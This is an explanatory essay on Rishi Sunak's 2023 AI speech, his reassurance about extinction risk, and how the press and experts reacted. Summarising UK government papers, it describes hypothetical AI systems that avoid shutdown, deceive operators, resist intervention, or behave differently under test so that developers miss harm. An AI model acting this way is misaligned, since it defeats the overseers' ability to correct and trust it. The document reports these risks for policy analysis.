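# Rishi Sunak's 2023 statement that AI "is not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now"

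## The speech and why Sunak gave it

On 26 October 2023, UK prime minister Rishi Sunak gave a speech about artificial intelligence at the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, in London. His office published the text as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Sunak warned that in extreme cases humanity might lose control of AI completely, and he quoted a public statement that puts extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He then said that nobody needed to lose sleep over this "right now" and that he did not want to be alarmist. Those two remarks ("the reassurance") took up a few seconds of a speech that was mostly about other things.

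Sunak was Conservative prime minister from 2022 to 2024 and had earlier been chancellor of the exchequer, the British finance minister. He was enthusiastic about technology and also wanted Britain to lead the world in making AI safe. He gave the speech the week before he was due to host the first AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November, at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War. The UK Government's press release for the speech, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, listed two main subjects for the summit. One was misuse, meaning people deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance by mounting cyberattacks or designing biological weapons, and the other was loss of control.

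### Loss of control and related terms

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Frontier AI*, a UK Government discussion paper published the day before the speech, described two ways it might happen. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems, because the systems are cheaper or better at making them, until taking the decisions back becomes impractical. Or a system might itself act to gain influence and avoid correction. It would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so while people tried to prevent it. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from goals the developers never intended, which specialists call misalignment.

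A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Sunak said humanity might lose control through this kind of AI, though the first of the two routes, the gradual handover, may not require one.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe. In October 2023, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, used a looser definition that also included "societal collapse".

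The government used "frontier AI" to mean general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In October 2023 these were mainly the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Those models no longer meet the definition because newer ones have surpassed them.

### What Sunak had said earlier in 2023

At the end of March, the government had proposed in a white paper to leave AI to each industry's existing regulators. Existential risk became part of Sunak's public work on 24 May, when he met the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a joint statement, published by the UK Government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats".

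Six days after that meeting, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released the one-sentence extinction statement. Its signatories hold that reducing the danger of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to whole societies. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that the organisers kept it short because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and they wanted to make it easier. The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all of those could still sign it.

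The extinction statement carried weight because of who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) leads with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award and the two most cited computer scientists. The heads of all three companies Sunak had just met also signed, namely Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but no leader of Meta did. Other signatories included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

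Sunak shared the statement online. STV News reported in *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* that he told broadcasters that reports of an existential risk would concern people, and added, "I want them to be reassured". He was therefore already reassuring people about extinction in May, five months before the Royal Society speech, but he did so by saying that the government was "looking very carefully" at the matter, not by telling them that the danger was too remote to worry about.

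A week later he was in Washington to see President Biden. Matt Clifford, who was advising him on a new AI taskforce, had just cautioned that within two years AI could be behind advances that "kill many humans". McGrath (2023), in *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*, reports Sunak's reply when Sky News raised the subject: "I'm not going to get into the business of scaremongering people". But he did not entirely dismiss the concern. He went straight on to say that the creators of the technology themselves talked of risks on the scale of nuclear war and pandemics, that people who heard this would "rightly be worried", and that he had been bringing the companies together for that reason. He also said that "regulation is important", which is slightly at odds with what he said in October.

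On 12 June Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference. In his prepared text, *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), he acknowledged that the pioneers of AI were warning of dangers up to "the most extreme risks of all". He promised £100 million for the taskforce, announced that the three companies would give it early or priority access to their models for safety research, and said that Britain would host the summit.

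Someone then asked Sunak whether he believed there was an existential risk. According to *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023), he began with jobs and misuse by "bad actors", and remarked that people have always used technology to do bad things. He then raised "capability overhang", by which he meant that a technology can do things its creators did not envisage, and "very significant risks that some would call existential", which he called "obviously concerning". Hassabis, who was on stage with him and had signed the extinction statement two weeks earlier, was more direct. He said the precautionary principle was the right course, given so much uncertainty and such large possible effects.

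### The government's discussion paper

On 25 October, the day before the speech, the government published three documents analysing the risks of AI: a main discussion paper, an assessment of generative AI up to 2025 that drew on intelligence sources, and a study of future risks by the Government Office for Science. The main paper and the future-risks study both state that they do not set out government policy.

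The main paper divides the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. The UK Government reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. Many thought it very unlikely, and some of them considered it a distraction from harms AI was already causing. Many others thought it "a real possibility" that people would lose control of advanced systems, perhaps permanently and with catastrophic results.

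There was less disagreement about the systems of 2023. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps without help, often got stuck in loops. No system could copy itself and keep running on the internet unaided. Officials judged that the systems' abilities did not pose a significant risk of this kind, though they saw early signs of abilities that might matter later. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with the help of a language model that favoured one opinion, and afterwards they agreed with that opinion considerably more often. Other researchers had found that models could keep up a lie in simple games of deception, and that larger models lied more persuasively.

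The finding that journalists reported on the day comes from the future-risks study, the UK Government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), not the main paper. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the study between April and September. It concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI that was misaligned or inadequately controlled. According to the study's next paragraph, many experts considered this a risk "with very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised".

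The study gives no figure for "very low". Its summary uses "highly unlikely" instead, which means 10 to 20 per cent on the intelligence analysts' yardstick printed at the back. It would be a mistake to apply that range here, because the officials were passing on what experts had told them, in loose terms, and nothing suggests that the experts had the yardstick in mind.

The UK Government was more exact about what would have to go wrong. A model would have to gain some control over critical systems, such as weapons or finance, and then be able to manipulate them while defeating every countermeasure. The study describes three ways this could happen. A self-improving system might pursue its goal in a harmful way and avoid being switched off. One company might get so far ahead that its model ran many key systems, which then failed together. Or people might come to depend, irreversibly, on machines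 they did not understand. Experts' guesses for when artificial general intelligence, AI that equals people across most mental tasks, would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The officials noted that many of the people who expected it to arrive early had a commercial interest in it.

### The speech in order

Sunak began with the opportunities of AI, which he would have liked to make the subject of his speech. That morning he had visited Moorfields Eye Hospital, where staff were building a model to diagnose blindness and predict heart attacks, strokes or Parkinson's disease from a single picture of the eye. He expected AI to change life as much as the industrial revolution, electricity or the internet had. But he called this the "easy speech" and said he would do "the right thing, not the easy thing" by being honest about the risks. "I won't hide them from you," he said, and pointed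 to the documents from the day before.

Sunak then listed the dangers. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. Terrorists could use it to spread fear and destruction, and criminals could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud or child sexual abuse. These are all forms of misuse. The last danger he listed was that, "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", humanity could lose control of AI completely, through what people sometimes call "super intelligence". Here he quoted the extinction statement in full and credited it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts.

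Sunak then offered reassurance, saying he wanted to be "completely clear" that this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now." His next sentence was "I don't want to be alarmist."

He added that there was "a real debate" and that some experts thought it would never happen at all. But he then said that, however uncertain and unlikely these risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if they came about. He argued that leaders had a responsibility "to take them seriously, and to act" because so many of the biggest developers were warning about these risks. He said he would act in three ways.

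The first was to keep people safe. Sunak said that only the companies building AI were testing whether it was safe, and they were competing to build the best models quickest, so the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because his government had a presumption in favour of innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead, the state would learn to test the models itself, and he announced the AI Safety Institute to do this.

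The institute opened a week later, on the last day of the Bletchley summit. It was the taskforce, renamed and made permanent, with Ian Hogarth still as chair, as the government explained in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Its founding paper, the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gives it three jobs: to test advanced AI systems, to do research on safety, and to share what it learns with governments, companies and the public. For loss of control, one of four areas for the early tests, staff were to look for abilities such as deceiving human operators or resisting their attempts to intervene. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. Companies were to share information with it voluntarily. In February 2025 a later government renamed it the AI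 Security Institute.

The second way Sunak acted was by holding the Bletchley summit. He defended inviting China by saying that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He said countries did not yet share an understanding of the risks, and he wanted them to agree on the first international statement about the nature of those risks. He also proposed a global panel of experts to report on the state of AI science, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The countries at the summit agreed to such a report, and the UK Government commissioned Bengio, one of the first names on the extinction statement, to chair the group that would write it.

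In the third part, on prosperity, Sunak gave the kind of speech he had said he would not give. He listed almost £1 billion for a supercomputer, £2.5 billion for quantum computers and £100 million for using AI against previously incurable diseases. He praised software that prepares document bundles for benefits tribunals. Preparing about 11 bundles used to take a week and now took less than an hour. He also said AI might help with nuclear fusion, world hunger, dementia and cancer.

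Sunak used the phrase "peace of mind" three times in the speech. Near the beginning he promised people "the peace of mind that we will keep you safe". After announcing the institute, he told the British people they should have peace of mind because their government was developing the most advanced protections of any country. Near the end he repeated the first promise word for word, shortly before asking his audience to look to the future "with optimism and hope".

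## What the reassurance claims and whether the argument holds

Within about a minute, Sunak described a possible catastrophe "in the most unlikely but extreme cases", told the public not to lose sleep over it, and said of such risks that "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act". Whether these statements are consistent depends on what he meant by a few ordinary words.

### What "this" refers to

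"This is not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over" comes straight after the extinction statement, which follows the sentence about losing control of AI. "This" therefore most naturally refers to loss of control and the extinction that might result. The singular "a risk" fits that reading, and so does Sunak's remark a moment later that some experts think "it will never happen at all". He could not have said that about fraud, because criminals were already using AI to run scams and steal login details, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*.

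"This" could instead cover the whole list of dangers, from bioweapons to disinformation. Sunak gave that reading some support when he switched to the plural, "these risks", shortly afterwards, and HuffPost UK's *Humanity Could 'Lose Control' Of Artificial Intelligence, Warns Rishi Sunak* applied the reassurance to "the risks" in general. But the plural could equally refer to loss of control and extinction. The wider reading makes the reassurance much harder to defend, because some of the dangers on the list had already arrived.

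Even on the narrow reading, Sunak conflated losing control of AI with human extinction. People could lose control of AI and survive, dependent on machines they could no longer overrule. AI could also contribute to extinction while under human control, for example if a terrorist group used it to design a pandemic pathogen. The extinction statement gives no mechanism, so a person could sign it without sharing the fear about superintelligence that Sunak quoted it to support.

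### "Right now"

In Sunak's sentence, "right now" applies to losing sleep. He said that people don't need to worry right now, which is not quite the same as saying that there is no danger right now. A thirty-year-old is decades from old age but already needs to think about a pension. Similarly, if dangerous AI were ten years away and making it safe took ten years, the time for concern would be now.

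Sunak had good support for his claim about the present danger, since his officials had judged that the systems of 2023 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind. But that judgement would hold only until more capable systems appeared, and Sunak did not say when the reassurance would lapse or how people would know that it had.

Sunak could have told people to think again when AI systems began to show certain abilities listed in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*. Experts thought these abilities would make an existential risk more likely. They include acting autonomously, evading shutdown, moving their own code between computers, cooperating with other highly capable systems, and improving themselves. The list also includes situational awareness, which might lead a model to behave differently in training than in use, so that its developers miss something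 harmful. This test would have been imprecise because, as the officials noted, nobody had agreed on how to measure such abilities.

His answer when asked about regulation after the speech suggests that he preferred to wait. According to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*, he said that as the government came to understand the risks, "if they manifest themselves", it would be better placed to choose the right action "at that moment". This is reasonable for a danger that gives small warnings before it does great harm. It is much less reasonable for the gradual handover of decisions to AI, because there may be no particular day on which the reassurance stops being true. The UK government had pointed out that human control becomes harder to restore as an economy depends more on AI systems, and that people might find the process difficult to stop even if many of them could see it happening.

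### "People" and "leaders"

Sunak said that "people" need not lose sleep and that "leaders" must act, which is a familiar division of labour. Families who live below a dam expect an engineer to inspect it, and they sleep better because the engineer takes the possibility of a collapse seriously. Later in the speech, Sunak gave government a similar role when he said that only nation states had "the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe".

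His wording was also milder than it may have sounded. Saying that people do not "need" to worry doesn't imply that worrying would be foolish, and losing sleep is a strong form of worry. Someone could agree with the sentence and still read about AI or write to their MP. Probably few listeners drew these distinctions, especially when he was also promising them "peace of mind".

### "Unlikely", and the experts who disagree

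Sunak placed loss of control among "the most unlikely" cases and then called the risks "uncertain and unlikely". An event can be unlikely without its probability being uncertain. The chance of throwing two sixes with fair dice is low, for example, but anyone can calculate it exactly. Nobody can calculate the chance of losing control of AI, so "unlikely" was Sunak's judgement, and he admitted he was unsure of it.

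Sunak did not put a number on the risk, but others have estimated related risks. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Parliament that he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. That figure, from his book *The Precipice*, covers pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change as well as AI. In a later survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts estimated that, if things carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered each had a 10 per cent or greater chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years.

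Neither figure is an estimate of the risk Sunak was talking about. Ord's is one person's judgement about several dangers combined, and the survey counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is very far from extinction. But the figures show that knowing a risk is "unlikely" isn't enough to decide how to respond to it. The word covers both a one in ten chance and a one in a million chance, which a sensible person would treat quite differently.

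Sunak next said that there was "a real debate", and he was right. The UK government described some researchers who thought that AI systems would reduce human control by default if development continued on its current path, and others who doubted that anyone could judge such hypothetical scenarios. However, disagreement among experts does not make a risk small. Suppose half of them put the chance of a catastrophe at zero, the other half put it at 10 per cent, and a minister cannot tell which half is right. If she gives them equal weight, her estimate should be 5 per cent. The sceptics' view halves her estimate, but she could ignore the risk only if she were sure that they were right.

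The debate is a good reason not to tell people that catastrophe is coming, but a weaker reason to tell them that they don't need to worry. Sunak may have meant only the former when he said he did not want to be "alarmist".

### Why the warning and the reassurance can both be right

Sunak then said that however unlikely the risks were, the consequences would be "incredibly serious", so leaders had to act. In *Managing existential risk from emerging technologies*, a chapter of the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report, Beckstead and Ord (2014) had already argued that policymakers must take account of improbable risks that could end humanity early.

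An example shows how this reasoning can support both halves of what Sunak said. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone in Britain, about 68 million people, over the next ten years. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the number who would die:

0.001 × 68,000,000 = 68,000

This is an average, not a forecast. In 999 cases out of 1,000 nobody dies, and in the remaining case everybody does.

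Suppose the government spends £100 million, the amount Sunak had put into his AI taskforce, and that this reduces the risk by one hundredth, from 0.1 per cent to 0.099 per cent. It has prevented 680 expected deaths at about £147,000 each, which is cheap by the standards of road safety. An individual citizen has a one in a thousand chance of dying this way during the decade, but losing sleep would make her worse off without reducing that chance. She is therefore right not to lose sleep over the risk, even though the government is right to spend money on reducing it.

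The calculation leaves out everyone outside Britain and everyone who would have been born later. Ord puts particular weight on future citizens, because a country cannot recover from an existential catastrophe. Including them makes the case for public spending much stronger, but it gives an individual citizen no more reason to lose sleep.

But much depends on the 0.1 per cent figure. If the chance were one in a million, the expected number of deaths would be 68, and the same £100 million would look extravagant if only deaths in Britain over the decade counted. If it were 10 per cent, the expected number would be 6.8 million, and every citizen would have a one in ten chance of being killed within ten years. Worrying would still not help them, but it would be odd for a prime minister to tell them that this was nothing to lose sleep over.

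### What the argument depends on

The reassurance therefore holds only if the danger is improbable or a long way off, and the government's own papers established neither. They reported that experts disagreed about how likely the danger was. The government also found that several people at the leading AI companies thought some form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was possible within five to ten years. Surveys from 2011 to 2022 had given dates ranging from 2040 to 2068 for a 50% chance of human-level AI.

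The officials also wrote five scenarios for 2030, which they called plausible but did not offer as predictions. In one, a company launches a service it describes as AGI, and testers cannot tell whether it has recognised the test and is hiding things from them. In another, AI disappoints its investors. A danger that might arrive in seven years is not a danger "right now", but it falls within the period people plan for when they take out a mortgage.

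The argument also depends on the government doing enough. Sunak said he was "completely confident" that Britain was doing "far more than other countries" to keep people safe, but a country can do more than all the others and still do too little. The UK government had acknowledged that adequate safety standards for these future risks did not yet exist, and that companies might not have enough economic incentive to develop advanced AI with sufficient guardrails. The AI Safety Institute was a serious attempt to improve this, but on the day of the speech it had only been announced.

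Later evidence makes this condition look more important. In scenarios published in 2026, the UK government warned that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms, without government intervention", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Yet in a briefing for a debate that January, the House of Lords Library reported that Britain still had no legislation specific to AI. Governments can act without passing laws, and the institute had by then set up teams working on keeping AI systems under control. But companies' cooperation with its testing was voluntary at the outset, which is a fairly weak reason for reassurance.

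Finally, if everyone accepted the reassurance, some of the pressure for the policies that justified it might disappear. Although one person's worry changes nothing, the worries of millions can change what a government does. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells, writing on the media law blog Inforrm, thought that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. Experts also told the UK government that the level of public engagement with AI would affect how well society dealt with its harms.

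This objection has limits. Sunak cited warnings from scientists and company heads, so his own case is better evidence that experts influence governments than that the public does. People can also press a government to act without losing sleep. The objection applies more to his promise of "peace of mind", which invited people to leave the matter to him.

### The questions afterwards

Journalists asked about these weak points. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, posted a list of the journalists' questions on Twitter, and a reader copied it into the comments under Häberli's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. ITV asked whether, if the risks were as big as Sunak said, the world should at least slow AI development long enough to understand and control them. Sky News asked whether he would back a moratorium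 on AGI development and what his red lines were. The *i* newspaper asked whether he would legislate, and whether it was enough to test models after companies had developed them or whether governments should stop companies from building the most dangerous ones.

The politics.co.uk log of the morning, *Rishi Sunak warns of ‘new dangers and new fears’*, records his reply to a question about slowing down, probably from ITV. He said that the government had published its report to be honest about the risks, and gave the example of "bad actors" whom AI would make more capable. He then offered "the reassurance that we are ahead of the curve on this", referring to the taskforce. According to the log, he did not say whether slowing down would be sensible.

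He was more direct about a moratorium, which he said would not be "practical or enforceable". He was objecting that a halt could not work, which leaves open whether one would be desirable if countries could enforce it. HuffPost UK also quotes him as saying of AI, "It's not going to stop." He repeated that Britain should not rush to legislate, and told City AM and others that something "more practical" could come later, "when we know exactly what we're dealing with". A red line would have committed him to more than that, because it would have named in advance an ability or event that required governments to step in, and at which his reassurance about "right now" would no longer apply.

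After Sunak said that people shouldn't lose sleep over "this stuff", the *Sun*'s reporter asked, "If not, why not?" The official text of the speech leaves out the question session, and neither the forum's list nor the politics.co.uk log gives his reply, so it is unclear which of his answers was to the *Sun*. He did say during the session that experts disagreed about whether and when the danger would arise. That would have been a natural reply and would have explained his own uncertainty, but it wouldn't have given anyone else a reason to be calm.

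## How journalists, scientists and AI safety advocates read it

The *Sun*'s reporter was unusual in asking about the reassurance itself. Most people who commented on the speech that autumn judged it as a whole, and several of its sharpest critics never mentioned the reassurance. The wider public mostly heard or read the reassurance in news reports, where its meaning depended on which of Sunak's other words journalists included.

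### How news outlets reported the sentence

LBC, a radio station, and the *Jersey Evening Post* used a report by the Press Association, a British news agency. LBC's version, *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023), opens with extinction. The reassurance comes in the tenth paragraph, straight after the extinction statement, and the report then turns to the Bletchley summit. It leaves out Sunak's next remark, that some experts thought extinction would never happen at all, so readers did not learn why he told them not to lose sleep over it.

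The same passage in the Jersey Evening Post's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) also lacks the sentence about losing control of AI. The extinction statement therefore comes right after a sentence about fraud and child sexual abuse, with no indication of how AI might kill everyone or that Sunak had been talking about "the most unlikely" cases. The cut also broadens the reassurance to cover extinction by any route, not only through a loss of control.

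HuffPost UK made the danger sound more likely and the reassurance broader. Its report quotes Sunak on losing control of AI but omits the words "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". It then applies his reassurance to "the risks", which in that report include weapons of mass destruction and crime gangs. Sunak had told people not to lose sleep over something he considered improbable, but in HuffPost UK's version he lists grim dangers, some of them already present, and tells people not to lose sleep over any of them.

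Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* describes AI risks in its first line as "serious but nothing to lose sleep over". This wording is broader still, and it omits "right now", which turns a remark about the autumn of 2023 into a permanent judgement on the technology. The article later quotes the passage at length, so a careful reader could correct the opening, but the quotation stops just before Sunak says that leaders have a responsibility to act.

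The Indian business news outlet Zee Business kept closest to the speech. *World's first AI Safety Institute to be set up in UK* applies the reassurance to superintelligence and loss of control, then quotes two more sentences about the debate among experts and the duty of leaders.

Other journalists emphasised different points. *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* (Chan, 2023), published by the Associated Press, led on regulation. The Morning Star's *Sunak's AI speech raises fears of worker exploitation and missed opportunities* (2023) reported that Sunak wanted the dangers of AI treated on a par with those of nuclear weapons and pandemics. But the extinction statement makes that comparison only for the risk of extinction, and Sunak did not extend it to AI's other dangers, such as fraud.

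Griffin's *How fear could stop us*, in the *Independent*, left out the reassurance. Griffin presented the speech as part of a wave of panic about AI, and wrote that Sunak had suggested the risk of an "all-powerful, malevolent" AI was too strong to ignore. Griffin added the malevolence, and an AI need not be malevolent for people to lose control of it. He mainly argued that too much fear could keep people from using AI in farming and medicine, so he might have agreed at least partly with Sunak's reassurance.

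### Alarming or balanced

*Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023), in the *Spectator*, suggested that "Dr Doom" seemed a more apt nickname for Sunak, at least at some points in the speech, than "Dr Death", which a scientist had called him during the Covid pandemic. Heale cited the passage on superintelligence and extinction but did not mention the reassurance about losing sleep. He ended more mildly, describing Sunak as a politician who liked to tell "hard truths" and was balancing AI's possible gains against its risks.

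Payne (2023), *Fearmongering about AI risks holding British business back*, an opinion piece in the *i* newspaper, has a similar gap between its headline and its text. Sebastian Payne, director of the centre-right think tank Onward, never uses the word "fearmongering" in the body. He says that nobody should dismiss the fears and that more oversight of AI development is essential. He describes ministers and officials as divided between "doomsters" and "optimists", with Sunak trying to speak to both. He worries that British policymakers tend to clamp down on anything new, and that Britain could lose as much by missing out on AI as from the technology itself. He thinks the health service, for example, can survive only by preventing more illness, with AI's help. He too judges the whole speech and does not discuss the reassurance about losing sleep.

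Neither writer gave a better reason for calling the speech alarming, which is that people will remember a prime minister bringing up human extinction, whatever he says next. For example, according to Tomorrow's Papers, a website that collects British front pages, the *Metro*'s front page called the speech a "doom-laden warning" even though it also reported that Sunak did not want to be alarmist and that people need not lose sleep.

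But to avoid this, Sunak would have had to leave out extinction the day after his own officials published a study saying they could not rule out an existential threat. He also had a practical reason to stress the danger, since a leader who wants other countries to act together on a danger must first persuade them that it exists. Heale quotes James Phillips, who had pointed out that Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce had a goal everyone understood, whereas governments did not even agree that AI was a big risk.

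The speech also gives little support to Payne's fear of a clampdown, since Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Matthew Lesh of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, praised him for this in *AI overregulation risks human progress* and warned that precautionary rules could damage investment.

Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought the speech was an attempt at balance. He was one of the few commentators to mention Sunak's reassurance, though only in half a sentence. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble* (2023), he wrote that Sunak was "counselling that there is not yet cause for alarm" while also raising the possibility of a superintelligence that could cause extinction. "Not yet" is a fair paraphrase of "right now", but Gill leaves out the distinction between the public, who did not need to worry, and leaders, who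 had to act.

Gill thought Sunak was right that governments should attend to unlikely dangers with very large effects, and gave Covid as an example. He also thought Sunak was sincere, because a summit on AI was unlikely to win many votes, though Heale reported that some people in Downing Street saw political gains in Sunak's fluency on technology. But Gill thought Sunak had not explained how optimism about technology and concern about extreme risks would fit together in practice, and wanted to lead the world's response before he had fully worked out Britain's own.

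Scientists put that objection more strongly in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of comments for journalists. Nicole Wheeler, who studies microbiology and computing at the University of Birmingham, said Sunak had suggested that Britain could "have it all", but that being the most attractive country for the industry would conflict with being the leader in safety. Kieran Zucker, a lecturer in health data science at Leeds, found it hard to see how anyone could put safety first while urging hospitals and offices to adopt tools whose safety the government admitted was unknown. He added that Sunak had said companies should not mark their own homework but seemed content to let them continue.

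These criticisms concern the whole speech, but they matter to the reassurance because it depended on the government doing enough, which Wheeler also disputed. Sunak had said that Britain was doing "far more than other countries", but she objected that he was counting only spending and that the European Union was much further ahead on rules. She also corrected his claim that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, noting that they hired outside consultants to do some of the testing.

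### AI safety advocates

Reactions varied widely among people who were already worried about extinction from AI. Some welcomed the warning and resented the reassurance.

The Existential Risk Observatory was delighted with the speech, calling it "the first real recognition of existential risk by a world leader" in a Twitter post that a reader copied under Häberli's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The group thought the journalists' questions were "even better" and said the next step was "convincing answers". It was judging the whole speech, and Sunak's reassurance came up only through the *Sun*'s question. Another forum reader was less enthusiastic, seeing "moderately strong and reasonable statements coming from a PM".

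The claim that Sunak was first needs qualification. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same extinction statement in her State of the Union address in September. In May, Sunak had put his name to a joint statement with the heads of the AI companies that included the phrase "existential threats". He went further in his October speech. Speaking at length and in his own name as a head of government, he described one way the catastrophe might happen and announced an institution to study it. But he only partly recognized the danger, since he also called it unlikely and told the public to leave it to others.

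Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter about AI and considers extinction a serious possibility, commented only "Good speech. Many good points." on Sunak's speech in *AI 35 Responsible Scaling Policies*.

People concerned with AI safety argued online about whether Sunak had played down the danger. One thought he was calling for faster development and mentioning safety only for show, and cited his optimistic ending as evidence. The critic thought it was worse that Sunak clearly understood the fears and still called them unlikely. The critic also distrusted the £100 million for the taskforce, because it would give the government influence over safety researchers rather than over companies, as regulation would have done.

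Someone else replied that this assumed a choice between speed and safety, which Sunak did not accept. He wanted to invest heavily in both, and the rules might be better if experts took time to work them out. The response was that a leader can comfortably want both only if he believes that making AI safe is fairly easy. Such a leader may well hire the engineers who promise success most confidently, and discover too late that they were wrong.

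The speech gives some evidence on both sides of the disagreement over whether Sunak thought AI safety was an easy problem. He said developers "don't always fully understand what their models could become capable of", which suggests he did not. But he went on to promise "peace of mind" before anybody had solved the problem.

A third view was that the speech revealed little about what Sunak believed, because he was talking to the general public. Even a prime minister who put the chance of disaster at 60 per cent would probably not say so publicly. Sunak's Conservatives were likely to lose the next election, and he needed the support of his own MPs until then. A starker warning might have looked desperate, and might also have made AI safety a party issue that Labour would drop on taking office.

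This reading is plausible as an account of the politics, but it tells us little about what Sunak believed. If he would have given the same speech whether he was frightened or relaxed, we can't use the speech to tell which he was. His actions are somewhat better evidence. He had set up a taskforce and called a summit, at some political risk, which suggests real concern. But he could equally have done so because he was privately alarmed or because he thought the danger was small but still worth taking precautions against.

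Little of this was directly about the reassurance. When it came up again after the Bletchley summit, Sunak defended it by pointing to disagreement among experts. One critic objected that such disagreement is no reason to sleep soundly, and that when Sunak said governments should act despite the uncertainty, he was describing what a worried person does. The first objection is right, but the second is only partly right, because a government can insure against a small risk without being especially anxious about it.

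### Whether extinction was the wrong subject

Many scientists cared little about Sunak's tone because they thought he should have been talking about something else. Mike Cook, a computer scientist at King's College London, told the Science Media Centre that "emotive claims" about terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction served only to "distract us from the AI risks that are happening right now". Cook and the others whose comments the centre collected were responding to the whole speech and to the government's papers.

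Wheeler gave a good example of the harms Cook had in mind. Sunak had praised the use of AI against benefit fraud, but she pointed out that an algorithm in Michigan had falsely accused more than 30,000 people of such fraud between 2013 and 2015, and that another in Australia had accused around 400,000 between 2015 and 2019. People with little money already had reason to lose sleep over such systems, because they find it very hard to contest a decision when nobody will explain how a computer reached it.

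Matthias Holweg, who studies operations management at Oxford, called fears of existential risk "misplaced" in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He argued that AI was several stages of development away from becoming that powerful or getting out of control, and that there was no credible path to its becoming sentient. He saw the "clear and present danger" in AI systems deciding who could get services such as finance and education. His argument about AI's stage of development supports Sunak's "right now" quite well. His argument about sentience is weaker, because a system could escape human control without being sentient.

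Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath gave the most technical argument for calm. Part of the fear of AI came from "emergent abilities", skills that language models seemed to pick up as they grew larger without anyone having programmed them, because dangerous abilities might appear the same way. His team had found that the models' memory and command of language, combined with in-context learning (the ability to do a task after seeing a few examples), could explain these skills, and they found no emergent reasoning. He concluded that people could deploy such models without worrying about hidden dangerous abilities, and that making the models bigger was unlikely to produce reasoning.

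His evidence was relevant to the models of 2023, and so to Sunak's claim about the present. It was much weaker evidence about future models, because developers could improve models in ways other than making them larger. They have since trained models specifically to reason, and these reason far better than the ones he studied.

Lionel Tarassenko, an engineer at Oxford, argued more generally against starting with distant dangers. He said extrapolation is so inexact that thinking about long-term risks without data is unlikely to achieve much. He preferred to collect data on what was already going wrong, for instance with driverless taxis in San Francisco, and use the lessons for more serious risks later.

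Wheeler disagreed with this approach, although she also worried about present harms. The risks in the government's report were "not over-hyped", she said, and safeguards had to be in place "well before we approach certainty that superintelligence is around the corner". She thought society could not safely wait for evidence of harm, particularly from models that developers release for anyone to download, because nobody can then monitor or restrict how people use them. Sunak had told reporters that Britain was "ahead of the curve", but Wheeler said "we are behind the curve" on the harms AI was already causing, and that the same must not happen with existential risks.

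Tarassenko's method works only if dangerous systems fail in small ways first and people have time to learn from those failures. Nobody in 2023 could say whether that would happen. This uncertainty supports Wheeler's position, because preparing too early does much less harm than preparing too late.

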